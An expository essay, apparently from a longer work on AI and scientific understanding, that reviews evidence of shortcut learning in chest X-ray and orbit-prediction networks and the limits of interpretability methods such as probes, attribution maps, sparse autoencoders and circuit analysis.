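Further confirmed predictions cannot raise the probability above 0.5/0.6, or about 0.83. So the argument works only if proxies that carry over are rare, and we need evidence to find out whether they are.

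### Chest X-rays from other hospitals

Much of the early evidence comes from chest X-rays. Pneumonia can make parts of the lungs look whiter, and radiologists routinely use this sign, so there is little empirical uncertainty about whether it accompanies the disease. A network that detects pneumonia well might therefore seem to use the same sign.

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) tested this with 158,323 X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center and a network of hospitals in Indiana. The main measure was the probability that a model scores a random X-ray with pneumonia higher than a random one without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1.

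A network trained on X-rays from both Mount Sinai and the NIH scored 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two places, but 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana. The 0.931 is less impressive than it looks, because the network scored only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai X-rays alone and 0.733 on the NIH ones alone. It did better on the mixture because 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays showed pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of the NIH ones.

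A rule that ignores the lungs and always gives Mount Sinai X-rays the higher score shows how much knowing the hospital helps. About 91% of the pneumonia cases came from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of the other X-rays came from the NIH. If we pick one pneumonia X-ray and one other X-ray at random, the rule ranks them correctly about 73% of the time. About 25% of the time, both come from the same hospital and the rule guesses at random. This gives a score of about 0.73 + 0.25/2, or 0.86. Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 for such a rule on their test set.

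A network could easily learn this rule. One trained to identify the hospital was right for 99.95% of the NIH X-rays and 99.98% of the Mount Sinai ones. It used a metal token that technicians place in the corner to mark the patient's left or right side, but most regions of an NIH X-ray were enough on their own to identify where it came from.

A network that could tell hospitals apart might still not use this ability to predict pneumonia. To find out, Zech and colleagues put together five groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. Every group had the same overall rate of pneumonia, but the cases were divided differently between the hospitals. They trained a network on each group:

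| Rate of pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Rate at the NIH | Score on new X-rays from both | Score in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The better a hospital's identity predicted pneumonia, the better the network did on images from the hospitals it was trained on, but this advantage disappeared on images from Indiana. When identity did not predict pneumonia, the network scored almost the same on both. Indiana had only 39 cases of pneumonia, so the last column is imprecise, but the pattern at the training hospitals is hard to explain unless the networks were using the hospital as a proxy.

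The small number of cases also shows how easily a network can pass an outside test. A network trained only at Mount Sinai scored 0.802 there and 0.756 in Indiana, a difference too small to be statistically significant. It did significantly worse at the NIH, scoring 0.717. Testing it only in Indiana would have given no clear warning of that drop.

A fall in the score is also ambiguous, because a network that looked only at lungs could score differently at Indiana and Mount Sinai. The Indiana patients were all outpatients, whereas most of the Mount Sinai patients were too ill to travel to the radiology department. The Mount Sinai labels counted an X-ray as positive even if the radiologist had mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility.

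### COVID-19 and the marker in the corner

During the first year of COVID-19, several groups reported networks that detected the disease accurately in chest X-rays. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020; journal version 2021), DeGrave, Janizek and Lee followed the same methods to find out what such networks had learned. The groups had taken their positive and negative X-rays from different sources. In the replication, the 408 positive X-rays came from a public collection gathered from scientific publications and websites, and the 112,120 negative ones came from the NIH. A network could therefore tell positive from negative X-rays by any systematic difference between the sources.

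The networks did well on new X-rays from these sources but lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. DeGrave and colleagues considered whether the two sets of labels might mean different things. Published X-rays probably show visible signs of the disease, whereas many of the Spanish patients had tested positive in a laboratory and might have had normal-looking lungs. But the gap remained when they counted a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19, and simpler models did no better.

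They then took one positive and one negative X-ray and swapped the markers that show the patient's left or right side, which tended to look different in the two sources. The network's odds that the patient had COVID-19 rose by a factor of about a million for the negative X-ray and fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive one. To check whether any disturbance would have such an effect, they also swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. Their p-values imply that none of these swaps lowered the odds for the positive X-ray as much as the marker swap did, and only four raised the odds for the negative one more.

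The X-rays contained real signs of disease that a network could learn. When DeGrave and colleagues trained other networks to make negative X-rays resemble positive ones, these networks changed the whiteness of the lungs as well as the markers. So validating the radiological signs more thoroughly would not have prevented the problem.

A network's score can fall even when the hospital stays the same. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, report that a COVID-19 network scored 0.76 on one set of X-rays and 0.67 on another from the same institution. The second set included patients from almost a year later. As in Indiana, the fall shows that something relevant had changed but doesn't identify the feature the network had been using.

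Proxies that carry over to new data are a more serious problem for the argument from repeated success. Zech and colleagues give the example of a collapsed lung, which doctors treat by inserting a chest tube. A network that learned to detect the tube would succeed wherever doctors use the same treatment, but it might miss patients who have just arrived in an emergency department and have no tube yet. DeGrave and colleagues found that their networks used the position of the patient's shoulders, and that this clue carried over from the first set of X-rays to the Spanish one. They conclude that real signs of COVID-19 accounted for only a minority of the performance. That estimate is rough, but at least some of the networks' success on the Spanish X-rays was due to a proxy.

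### Orbits without forces

In these hospital studies, nobody knew the exact rule a network should have learned. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, chose a case where the rule is known. They used Newton's laws to simulate 10 million sequences of planetary positions, each from a different solar system with up to ten planets. They trained a transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, to predict each position from the earlier ones. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions in solar systems it had not seen.

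The network's confirmed predictions are excellent validation by ordinary standards, and there is no serious empirical uncertainty about whether gravity acts on planets. But the network could have succeeded by representing something other than forces. Kepler predicted orbits very well by treating them as ellipses, before anyone had the law of gravitation.

Vafa and colleagues tested this by giving the network new tasks. In Newtonian mechanics, the positions, velocities and masses of the bodies determine what happens next. If a network represents these quantities, it should learn any simple function of them from a few examples. The researchers created 100 small sets of examples of such functions, fine-tuned the network on each (trained it a little further) and tested it on new cases. It often gave similar answers for orbits with very different positions, velocities and masses, and different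 answers for orbits in which these were almost the same.

They also asked for the force itself. They gave the network the true force at 1% of the points on the orbits of our own solar system, and its estimates for the other points were poor. After fine-tuning it on thousands of simulated systems, they used a program that searches for formulas to describe the forces it predicted. Newton's law makes the force proportional to *m*₁*m*₂/*r*², where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses and *r* is the distance between them. The program found a different formula for each of five samples, including these:

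*F* ∝ cos(cos(2.19 × *m*₁))

*F* ∝ sin(*r* + 8569.2 + 1/*m*₁)

Neither formula makes physical sense, and the first doesn't depend on distance. A very simple method that received the true positions, velocities and masses recovered Newton's law from the same data for all five samples, so the examples didn't cause the failure. The large difference in mass between planets and their suns didn't cause it either, because the program again found a wrong formula when Vafa and colleagues trained another network on pairs of bodies with similar masses.

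They conclude that the network behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. This would fit Freeborn's Fractured Understanding Hypothesis, that deep learning systems often rely on disconnected parts that work locally. But the five formulas are weak evidence for five separate laws, because a program that has to fit a formula to poor predictions will return an arbitrary one, which may well change with the sample.

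In a similar experiment, networks trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello predicted legal moves nearly every time. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned one to reconstruct the board, it often got pieces wrong but produced a board with exactly the same legal moves as the real one. The network seems to have kept track of enough of the board to predict legal moves.

Fine-tuning changes the network, so a poor result may reflect the changed network rather than the original. *The Observer Effect in World Models* (2026), subtitled "Invasive Adaptation Corrupts Latent Physics", discusses this concern. The force tests show that the network had no representation of force that it could readily use for a new task, but it may still have had one that it couldn't readily use.

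### A different network for the same orbits

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, got a different result by changing the network. They traced part of the earlier failure to how Vafa and colleagues had entered the positions. Each coordinate went into one of 7,000 bins, and the network started training with no information about which bins were adjacent. Liu and colleagues found that the trained network had learned this only roughly. For example, the points of a circular orbit ended up in four blurred clouds. Without accurate positions, the network could hardly have calculated distances, let alone forces.

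They therefore gave their own network the coordinates as ordinary numbers, and added random errors during training so that it would learn to correct for its own mistakes. They also varied how many past positions it could use. To find out what it represented, they checked how accurately a weighted sum of its activations could reproduce the force on the planet or the dimensions of its elliptical orbit. A score of 1 means perfectly:

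| Past positions available | Score for the force | Score for the ellipse | Error in predicted orbits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 | higher |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 | lower |

It makes sense that a network given only two positions would calculate something like a force. Suppose a planet moves in a circle of radius 1 around a sun at (0, 0), with speed 1 and acceleration 1 towards the sun. Two positions recorded 0.2 units of time apart might be (0.980, −0.199) and (1, 0). Without any force, the planet would continue in a straight line and reach (1.020, 0.199) after another 0.2 units. The sun's pull shifts it by about 0.2² × 1 = 0.04 towards the sun, which gives (0.980, 0.199), its correct position to three decimal places. With 100 positions, the network can instead fit an ellipse and continue the curve, which is less sensitive to small errors.

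The network that represented forces less accurately therefore made better predictions. A physicist who tested the two networks' predictions to find the one that better represents forces would choose the wrong one.

This does not refute Vafa and colleagues, whose network had a harder task. The masses of their suns varied, whereas Liu and colleagues kept the sun's pull at the same strength in every system and used only one time interval. Liu and colleagues also used a different kind of test, which they acknowledge requires knowing in advance which quantity to look for. But their result shows that a transformer can represent forces, and that whether it does can depend more on the network's design than on how well it predicts. Freeborn holds that unified solutions do occur, typically when something strongly favours simpler solutions and the domain contains a regularity to discover. Limiting the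 network to two positions may have favoured a simpler solution.

### Nearly the same outputs from different features

The two orbit networks made somewhat different predictions, so perhaps a stricter comparison would have revealed the difference in what they represented. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, which they presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, prove that even almost identical outputs need not come from similar representations. Their result covers networks that calculate the probability of a label *y* for an input *x* in this way:

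*p*(*y* | *x*) = exp(*f*(*x*) · *g*(*y*)) / Σ exp(*f*(*x*) · *g*(*y*′))

Here *f*(*x*) is a list of *M* activations that the network computes from the input, and *g*(*y*) is a list of *M* weights for the label. The dot means that we multiply the matching numbers and add the results, and the denominator sums over all the labels. Many image classifiers and language models have this form.

If two such networks give exactly the same probabilities for every input, their activations are the same up to an invertible linear transformation, such as a rotation or a stretch. This is a known theorem, which assumes that the activations and weights of at least one network vary in all *M* dimensions. Nielsen and colleagues asked what happens if the probabilities are only nearly the same.

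A small example similar to their construction shows what can go wrong. Take two networks that sort pictures into four classes, with *M* = 2. Each gives the following activations for every picture in a class:

| | Wolf | Dog | Ship | Truck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First network | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (0, −1) | (−1, 0) |
| Second network | (0, 1) | (0, −1) | (1, 0) | (−1, 0) |

Let each label's weights be ten times the activations for its class. When the first network receives a picture of a wolf, the four products are 10, 0, −10 and 0, so the probability of "wolf" is e¹⁰/(e¹⁰ + 2 + e⁻¹⁰), or about 0.9999. The second network's products are 10, −10, 0 and 0, which give the same probability. Both networks give the correct label this probability for every picture, but no linear transformation takes one set of activations to the other. The first network's activations for wolf and ship add up to (0,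 0), and any linear transformation would keep that sum at (0, 0). The second network's activations for wolf and ship add up to (1, 1).

If we increase the weights, both networks' probabilities for the correct class get as close to 1 as we like, while their activations stay as different as before. Nielsen and colleagues prove that such pairs exist whenever there are at least *M* + 1 labels. If each input in the data has only one label, both networks can come arbitrarily close to the best possible fit to the data, which is the goal of training.

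The proof assumes that the networks are large enough to compute the functions it requires. It shows that such pairs exist, not that training tends to produce them. However, Nielsen and colleagues also trained networks on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, and found that some that performed similarly well had quite different representations. On artificial data, wider networks (those with more units per layer) tended to have more similar representations, so the problem may be smaller for large networks.

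In the example, the first network gives a wolf picture a probability of about 0.00005 of being a dog, and the second about 0.000000002. This difference hardly affects measures of accuracy, but it reflects where each network places dogs in relation to wolves. Nielsen and colleagues also define a distance between outputs that is sensitive to the logarithms of such small probabilities, and prove that networks close by this measure do have similar representations.

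Two similar networks could still both rely on snow, so this would not tell the zoologist what either of them represents. Even perfect agreement in outputs would also give her no reason to think that her fortieth unit stands for muzzle shape. If we apply the same rotation to all the activations and all the label weights, their dot products and the outputs stay the same, but each unit now contains a mixture of what several units contained before.

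### What the data are a proxy for

Representational uncertainty also concerns the data, and the statistician Tyler McCormick makes a related argument in *Position*. He notes that scientists rarely observe the causes they are interested in and have to rely on proxies. They need to know what a proxy stands for and how closely it follows the underlying cause. He argues that data with many variables and no experimental control cannot settle both questions without further assumptions or a different kind of data.

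One of his examples is the theory that bad air causes disease. Foul smells did predict outbreaks. Suppose smell and illness have a correlation of 0.6, and smell is linked to illness only through some underlying cause. In a simple linear model, the 0.6 is the correlation of smell with the cause multiplied by the correlation of the cause with illness. Smell might be a perfect measure of bad air, which is moderately related to illness (1 × 0.6). Or it might be a rough measure of contaminated water, which is perfectly related to illness (0.6 × 1). More observations of smells and illnesses would give a more precise estimate of the 0.6 but would not help us choose between these explanations.

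McCormick proves something similar for a case that should be easy, in which each group of measurements depends on a single hidden cause and preserves all the information about it. The measurements are still compatible with any one-to-one recoding of the causes, and sometimes with swapping the causes with one another. Adding independent noise to each group doesn't remove the ambiguity. This result alone is modest, since converting Celsius to Fahrenheit doesn't change what a thermometer measures. The history of the bad-air theory better supports his broader claim.

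He also argues that adding variables can make things worse. Thirty yes-or-no variables have over a billion possible combinations, so even a million patients would leave almost all of them unobserved. Two accounts of what the variables stand for could agree on every patient observed so far but disagree about the next unusual one.

McCormick recommends "identifying structure", which means assumptions about the cause and about how the measurements arise from it, together with data that distinguish between the rival accounts. For diseases, that required evidence that separated smells from exposure to microbes. McCormick thinks Mendel succeeded with peas because Mendel controlled which plants he crossed and considered only a few hypotheses.

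### Outside tests that can tell features apart

A test can reduce representational uncertainty without opening the network, but only if the network would probably give different outputs depending on which feature it relied on. Testing on more X-rays from the same hospitals doesn't meet this condition, and neither does stronger evidence that whiter lungs indicate pneumonia. Testing on X-rays from a new hospital meets it for proxies that work differently there.

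Researchers can also break the connection between a proxy and the outcome, as Zech and colleagues did when they balanced their data so that both hospitals had the same rate of pneumonia. This is more informative than testing the network on X-rays from Indiana, where many things changed at once. But it rules out only the proxy they balanced, so the network with consistent scores may still have relied on things besides the lungs.

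Editing the input is even more direct, because the rest of the picture stays the same. DeGrave and colleagues swapped the markers without changing the patients' lungs, so the lungs could not explain the difference in the output. Researchers can also hide the intended feature, as Dawei Wang did when he covered the faces in dating photographs. If the network still succeeds, it must be able to use something else. If it fails, it probably needed something in the hidden area, though not necessarily the intended feature.

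New tasks can also help if there is a suitable comparison, because a network that learns a new task well might have learned everything from the new examples. To check for this in Othello, Vafa and colleagues gave the same examples to transformers with and without earlier training on the game. The task was to say which colour had more pieces on the board. The network with earlier training was right 95.6% of the time and the other 75.4%, so the earlier training had evidently taught it something useful about the board, though not necessarily everything.

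All of these tests depend on someone suspecting the right feature. At Mount Sinai, a network could tell emergency department X-rays from ward X-rays without error, and the rate of pneumonia differed between the two groups. Zech and colleagues learned why only by looking through the images by hand. The departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the system stored the emergency department's X-rays with black and white reversed. Similarly, DeGrave and colleagues thought of testing the shoulders only because maps of what influenced the network's output kept highlighting them.

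## What inspecting a network can establish about its features

Tamir and Shech recommend inspecting a network's hidden layers. Whether this can remove representational uncertainty depends on what we want to establish about an internal feature. The internal feature carries information about the intended feature if knowing the value of one would help predict the other. The network uses the internal feature if changing it would change the output. The internal feature stands for the intended feature, rather than a proxy, only if it follows the intended feature in cases where the intended feature and the proxy differ.

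The tag network from the hospital example shows why these claims need separate evidence. Suppose one of its units detects the tag. That unit stands for the tag rather than for lesions, even though the network uses it for every output and it carries a good deal of information about lesions. At the first hospital, 82% of scans with a tag show a lesion, compared with 18% of scans without one.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, paraphrase Harding's three criteria for whether activations represent a property. The activations must carry information about the property, the network must use that information, and the activations must be able to misrepresent the property. To test for misrepresentation, a researcher copies activations from an input that has the property into the network's run on an input that lacks it. The network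 should then tend to treat the second input as if it had the property. *Representation in large language models* (2025) argues against including the third criterion.

A proxy can also pass the misrepresentation test. If the researcher copies the tag unit's activation from the network's run on a scan with both marks into its run on a scan with neither, the network will output "diseased". If she believes the unit detects lesions, she will think the network has misrepresented the scan as containing a lesion.

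### Attribution maps

An attribution map scores each part of an input by its influence on the output. The simplest kind, a saliency map, shows how much the score for "wolf" would change if each pixel became very slightly brighter. On Sullivan's view, such a map can expose a classifier that relies on snow. But the zoologist could learn only about small changes to one photograph, even from a perfect map. When a network's confidence is already near its maximum, a slight change to the muzzle may barely affect the output, even if removing the muzzle would change it completely.

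The scores can also depend on arbitrary choices. Some maps multiply the output's sensitivity to each input by that input's value. If a network has a single input *x* and outputs 2*x*, then when *x* is 0.5, the output is 1 and the input's score is 2 × 0.5 = 1. If we record every input as one unit higher and subtract 2 at the end to compensate, the input becomes 1.5 and the output is still 2 × 1.5 − 2 = 1, but the score rises to 2 × 1.5 = 3. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, cite research showing that attributions can shift in this way when the meaning of the input stays the same.

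They also note that SHAP values, which Sullivan mentions, divide credit arbitrarily among correlated features. A SHAP value is the average change in the network's expected output when we learn the value of an input, taken over the different orders in which we could learn the inputs. Consider the tag network and a scan from the first hospital that has both marks. We can write "diseased" as 1 and "healthy" as 0, so the expected output is 0.5 before we know anything about the scan:

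| Order | Change from learning about the lesion | Change from learning about the tag |
|---|---|---|
| Lesion first | from 0.50 to 0.82 | from 0.82 to 1 |
| Tag first | none | from 0.50 to 1 |
| Average change | 0.16 | 0.34 |

The lesion gets about a third of the credit even though the network doesn't use it. Because 82% of scans with a lesion have a tag, knowing whether a scan has a lesion changes what we expect the network to do. An analyst who filled in the missing tag at random, regardless of the lesion, would give the lesion no credit.

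In a well-known test of saliency maps, cited by Joshi and colleagues, Adebayo and colleagues replaced a network's trained weights with random ones and found that some maps stayed much the same. A network with random weights has not learned anything about wolves. If it produces the same map as the trained network, the map probably reflects something in the photograph, such as the outlines of objects, rather than what the trained network has learned. A map that changes passes the test, but this shows only that it depends on the trained weights in some way.

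### Probes

A probe is a simple classifier that someone trains on a network's activations to predict a property of the input. The hospital researcher could record the activations *a* in one layer for many scans, label each scan by whether it shows a lesion, and fit weights *w* and a constant *b*:

*probability of a lesion* = σ(*w* · *a* + *b*)

Here σ turns any number into a probability. The network does not change. If the probe is accurate on new scans, the layer carries information about lesions that a weighted sum can extract. Liu and colleagues used a similar method to look for forces in their orbit networks.

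Activations can easily carry information. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) compares this to the way smoke carries information about fire and thermometers about temperature. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) shows that, under a mild assumption, the language model BERT's activations contain as much information about a linguistic property as the sentence itself does. The paper concludes that researchers should always use the best probe they can. However, under that assumption a perfect probe would tell us no more than we could learn from the sentence, so people studying the network usually care whether a simple probe can extract the property.

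Even a simple probe may succeed by memorising. Hewitt and Liang checked for this in 2019 with control tasks, in which probes predicted random labels. According to Joshi and colleagues, probes achieved high accuracy on these labels too. Their example is a probe that predicts parts of speech from BERT's activations with over 97% accuracy. This figure is hard to interpret without knowing the same probe's accuracy on random labels.

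Elazar and colleagues tested whether a model uses the information a probe finds in its activations. They removed that information and measured how much worse the model did. According to Joshi and colleagues, Elazar's team concluded that a probe's accuracy on a property is not correlated with how important that property is for the model's task.

A probe could pass both tests and still have found a proxy. If the researcher trained a probe to detect lesions from the tag unit, it would be correct on 82% of scans at the first hospital, but on only half if she gave the scans random labels. Removing the unit's information would also ruin the network's performance.

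The best results with probes come from cases where researchers already know the right answer. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* discusses a network that Li and colleagues trained only on lists of moves from Othello games. Their probes recovered the state of the board from the network. The moves completely determine the board, so the researchers could label every position correctly and create any position they wanted to test.

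### Changing an internal feature

Researchers can test whether a network uses an internal feature by changing the feature and observing the output. They can set it to zero (ablation), replace it with its value for another input (activation patching), or add a fixed pattern to the activations (steering). Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that researchers can intervene at any point in a network with great precision and reproduce each experiment perfectly. Few other sciences offer such good experimental conditions. A change in the output is strong evidence that the feature can affect it.

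If the output does not change, the result is harder to interpret. Suppose two units both detect lesions and the network outputs "diseased" when either is active. Ablating one would not change any output, so the researcher might wrongly conclude that the network doesn't use it. Joshi and colleagues add that when patching does change the output, it shows only that the patched component is sufficient to shift the output on the inputs tested. Other components might have the same effect, and the network might not need the patched one.

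We also can't determine what to call the feature by intervening on it. Joshi and colleagues consider a feature that seems to represent honesty. If the honest texts in the researchers' examples are also the formal ones, "honesty" and "formality" fit the feature equally well. Steering with it might then make the model's answers both more honest and more formal, which would not help the researchers choose between the labels. They would need honest but informal texts and formal but dishonest ones.

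### Sparse autoencoders

With probes, someone has to say in advance which feature to look for. Sparse autoencoders are supposed to find the candidates. Single units often respond to several unrelated things, perhaps because networks have more features than units and represent each feature as a direction, a pattern of activation across many units. A sparse autoencoder tries to recover these directions by approximating each list of activations *x* as a sum:

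*x* ≈ *z*₁*d*₁ + *z*₂*d*₂ + … + *z*ₘ*d*ₘ

The *d*'s are the directions, which are the same for every input, and the *z*'s give the strength of each direction in a particular input. In the standard version, training minimises the squared error of the approximation plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the *z*'s, which drives most of them to zero. Researchers then look at the inputs for which a given *z* is large and try to describe what those inputs have in common.

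If this worked, the zoologist would get separate entries for muzzles and snow and could test which of them the network uses, but the penalty can be lower when the two are merged. Suppose a wolf's muzzle adds (1, 0) to the activations of two units, snow adds (0, 1), and the two always occur together, so photographs of wolves produce (1, 1). With a separate direction for each, the two *z*'s are both 1 and add up to 2. The diagonal direction (0.71, 0.71) gives the same activations with a single *z* of 1.41. Because this lowers the penalty, training would produce the diagonal, which fits the labels "muzzle" and "snow" equally well. Joshi and colleagues cite research reporting that sparse autoencoders trained on real language models also merge correlated features.

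Early results were encouraging. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) reported that features from autoencoders consistently scored higher on interpretability than features from other methods. To score a feature, researchers have a language model describe it from passages where it is active, then test whether a language model can use the description to predict where else the feature will be active.

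Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) later tested these scores in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They took Pythia language models with between 70 million and about 7 billion parameters, replaced the trained weights with random numbers, and trained autoencoders on the resulting activations. For the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the scores of the trained and randomised versions overlapped. The scores fell nearly to chance only in a control condition where each word got a new random code every time it occurred.

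A random network still produces similar activations each time it receives the same word. An autoencoder can therefore find a feature that is active for the word "Paris", and a language model can describe it correctly. The feature carries information about the text, but the network hasn't learned the feature. Heap and colleagues did find one difference that the scores didn't reflect. In the trained models, features in later layers were less tied to single words than those in earlier layers, whereas in the randomised models the later features stayed simple.

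They also mention two earlier studies, one on chess and one on single-layer language models, in which similar tests distinguished trained from random networks. In their own results, the gap between trained and random networks was wider for small models. So we can't conclude that the features found in trained networks are spurious. But a high interpretability score is weak evidence that a network has learned a feature, and no evidence that the network uses that feature.

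### Planted features

Researchers can check whether autoencoders find the right features by training them on artificial activations built from known features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested four types of autoencoder this way. Each activation combined about 20 of 3,200 random directions in a space of only 100 dimensions. When every direction was equally common, one type, TopK, recovered 99.9% of them. The other three recovered almost none, although they accounted for about two-thirds of the variance in the activations.

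Korznikov and colleagues think TopK succeeded because it strictly limits how many directions it can use for each input, which leaves less room for alternative solutions. The researchers also helped it by giving the autoencoder exactly as many directions as they had planted and setting its limit to the true average of 20, which nobody can do with a real network.

They then made the test more realistic by varying how often each direction appeared, from about three in a million inputs to six in a hundred. TopK now recovered 43% of the directions and the other three recovered 7–9%, mostly the common ones, although all four accounted for 71% of the variance. This matters because the feature a researcher hopes to discover, such as an early sign of a disease, may well be rare.

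Nobody knows the true features of real language models, so Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary autoencoders with versions whose directions or activation patterns they fixed at random or kept close to random values. These versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for the ordinary ones, and 0.73 against 0.72 on a test of how precisely researchers could edit the model's answers. One version let each direction move up to about 37 degrees from its random starting point. In a space with thousands of dimensions, that may be enough room to learn a good deal, so this version was not really random. But if the scores measured how well an autoencoder had found the true directions, we would expect the restriction to lower them more.

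Some of the standard measures of sparse autoencoders may be misleading. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) examined six of them. One, which is relevant to the problem of proxies, uses a probe trained on biased examples, such as a set in which all the doctors are men. Researchers remove the autoencoder features most associated with gender and measure how much of the probe's bias disappears. With some settings, the score fell as the autoencoders received more training, which would imply that training made them worse.

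Chanin also tested this measure on artificial activations from the *SynthSAEBench* benchmark (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026). The version he used has 16,384 planted features, many of which can occur only when another feature is also present. When he removed many autoencoder features at once, the measure gave lower scores to autoencoders that had recovered the planted features better. The most reliable measure in the audit used probes on 113 datasets instead of 5, but even it had trouble ranking autoencoders of similar design.

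### Simple features are easier to find

Some features are also much more prominent in a network's activations than others that matter just as much. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a network that learned to classify each input in two ways, one based on a simple, linear feature of the input and the other on a complicated, nonlinear one. The network got both classifications right for every new input, but the simple feature explained over 50% of the variance in the last hidden layer's activations, while the complicated one explained only about 5%.

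Variance is a poor guide to a signal's importance because later weights can rescale the signal. If one signal in the activations is always 3 or −3 and another is always 1 or −1, and each value is equally common, their variances are 9 and 1. But if the next layer multiplies the first by 1 and the second by 3, each contributes 3 or −3 to the output.

Lampinen and colleagues give two main reasons for the difference in variance. First, networks tend to learn simple features first, and the gap narrowed when the researchers trained a network on the complicated feature first. Second, there are several ways to compute a complicated feature, and a network that mixes them spreads the feature's variance over more dimensions. Features that are common in the data are also over-represented.

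A method that looks for the largest patterns in the activations will therefore find the simple feature and may miss the complicated one. The same is probably true of sparse autoencoders, because their training rewards them for reproducing variance. In the hospital example, a printed tag is presumably easier to detect than a lesion, so a network that used both equally might look as if it relied mainly on the tag. In Lampinen and colleagues' network, researchers who knew what to look for could still decode the complicated feature from the activations, and changing it affected the network's behaviour as expected.

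Another way to interpret a network is to compare it with a system that we understand better. In representational similarity analysis, researchers measure the distance between each pair of inputs in each system's activations, then correlate the two sets of distances. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022), in *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, point out that two systems can respond to completely different features of the inputs and still have highly correlated distances. They demonstrate this with two mathematical functions that transform their inputs very differently. The distances were highly correlated for a set of birds and bicycles, but not for a set of dogs and aeroplanes.

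The lesion network and the tag network show the same effect. Let the distance between two scans be 0 in the lesion network if both or neither have a lesion, and 1 otherwise, and do the same with tags for the tag network. The correlation between the two sets of distances then depends on the scans:

| Scans in the comparison | Correlation between the distances |
|---|---|
| The 820 scans from the first hospital on which the lesion and tag agree | 1 |
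| All 1,000 scans from the first hospital | 0.41 |
| Scans from the second hospital, where tags are unrelated to illness | 0 |

A researcher who used only the first group would conclude that the two networks represent the scans identically. The opposite mistake is also possible. In one of Lampinen and colleagues' comparisons, networks trained on the same complicated tasks looked less similar to one another than to networks trained on simpler tasks.

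### Several explanations of one network

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) tested whether someone with complete access to a network could work out the one correct explanation of what it does. The network was small enough to check every possibility. It had two hidden layers of three units each and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. The researchers ran every circuit in the network on its own, where a circuit is a set of units and connections that leads from the inputs to the output.

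Researchers found 85 circuits in a network that each computed XOR perfectly. They then found an average of 536 ways per circuit to interpret its units as logic gates, or 45,543 in total. They also started from two algorithms for computing XOR and searched for parts of the network that behaved like each algorithm's steps when they intervened on them. Both algorithms matched the network perfectly, through a total of 159 different mappings.

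It is easy to see how a single unit can have more than one interpretation. Suppose a unit adds its two inputs:

| Inputs | Activation | "On" if above 0.5 | "On" if above 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 | off | off |
| 0 and 1 | 1 | on | off |
| 1 and 0 | 1 | on | off |
| 1 and 1 | 2 | on | on |

The unit computes OR with the lower threshold and AND with the higher one. We can't tell which threshold to use from the unit itself, though the way later units respond to it may rule one out.

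When Méloux and colleagues widened a network's hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. The number fell as they trained a network on more tasks at once, up to about four, which suggests that training on more tasks may reduce the number of possible interpretations. But they also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. They accept that large language models may not have the same problem, but argue that someone would need to show why not.

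These totals overstate the disagreement somewhat. Two circuits can differ by a single unit, and Méloux and colleagues count the same algorithm in two places as two explanations. A scientist may also not need to choose between the explanations. If every valid circuit in the zoologist's network started from the muzzle, she could learn that the network relies on the muzzle without knowing which circuit was right. The disagreement is more serious when two different algorithms fit, because they give the same units different meanings.

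One response is that an explanation only has to be useful. Méloux and colleagues describe a debade in which Makelov and colleagues warned that interventions can activate dormant pathways in a network and so misrepresent how it works. Wu and colleagues replied that such an explanation can still help people predict and manipulate the network. This is a good reply for an engineer who wants to control the network's output, but it doesn't help the zoologist, who hopes to learn about wolves from the features the network normally uses.

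### Matching claims to evidence

Joshi and colleagues try to make such disagreements more precise with Judea Pearl's causal hierarchy, which has three levels. Association concerns whether two things go together, intervention concerns whether changing one changes the other, and counterfactuals concern what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. Evidence from one level does not establish a claim at a higher one. For the four methods, their analysis implies roughly the following:

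| Method | Level of evidence | A claim it can support | A stronger claim that needs more evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution map | Association | The output is sensitive to this part of this input. | The network generally relies on this part. |
| Probe | Association | We can decode the property from this layer. | The network encodes the property. |
| Changing an internal feature | Intervention | Changing the feature changes the output on the inputs tested. | This is the mechanism behind the output. |
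| Sparse autoencoder | Association | A few directions at a time approximately reproduce the activations. | These directions are the network's concepts. |

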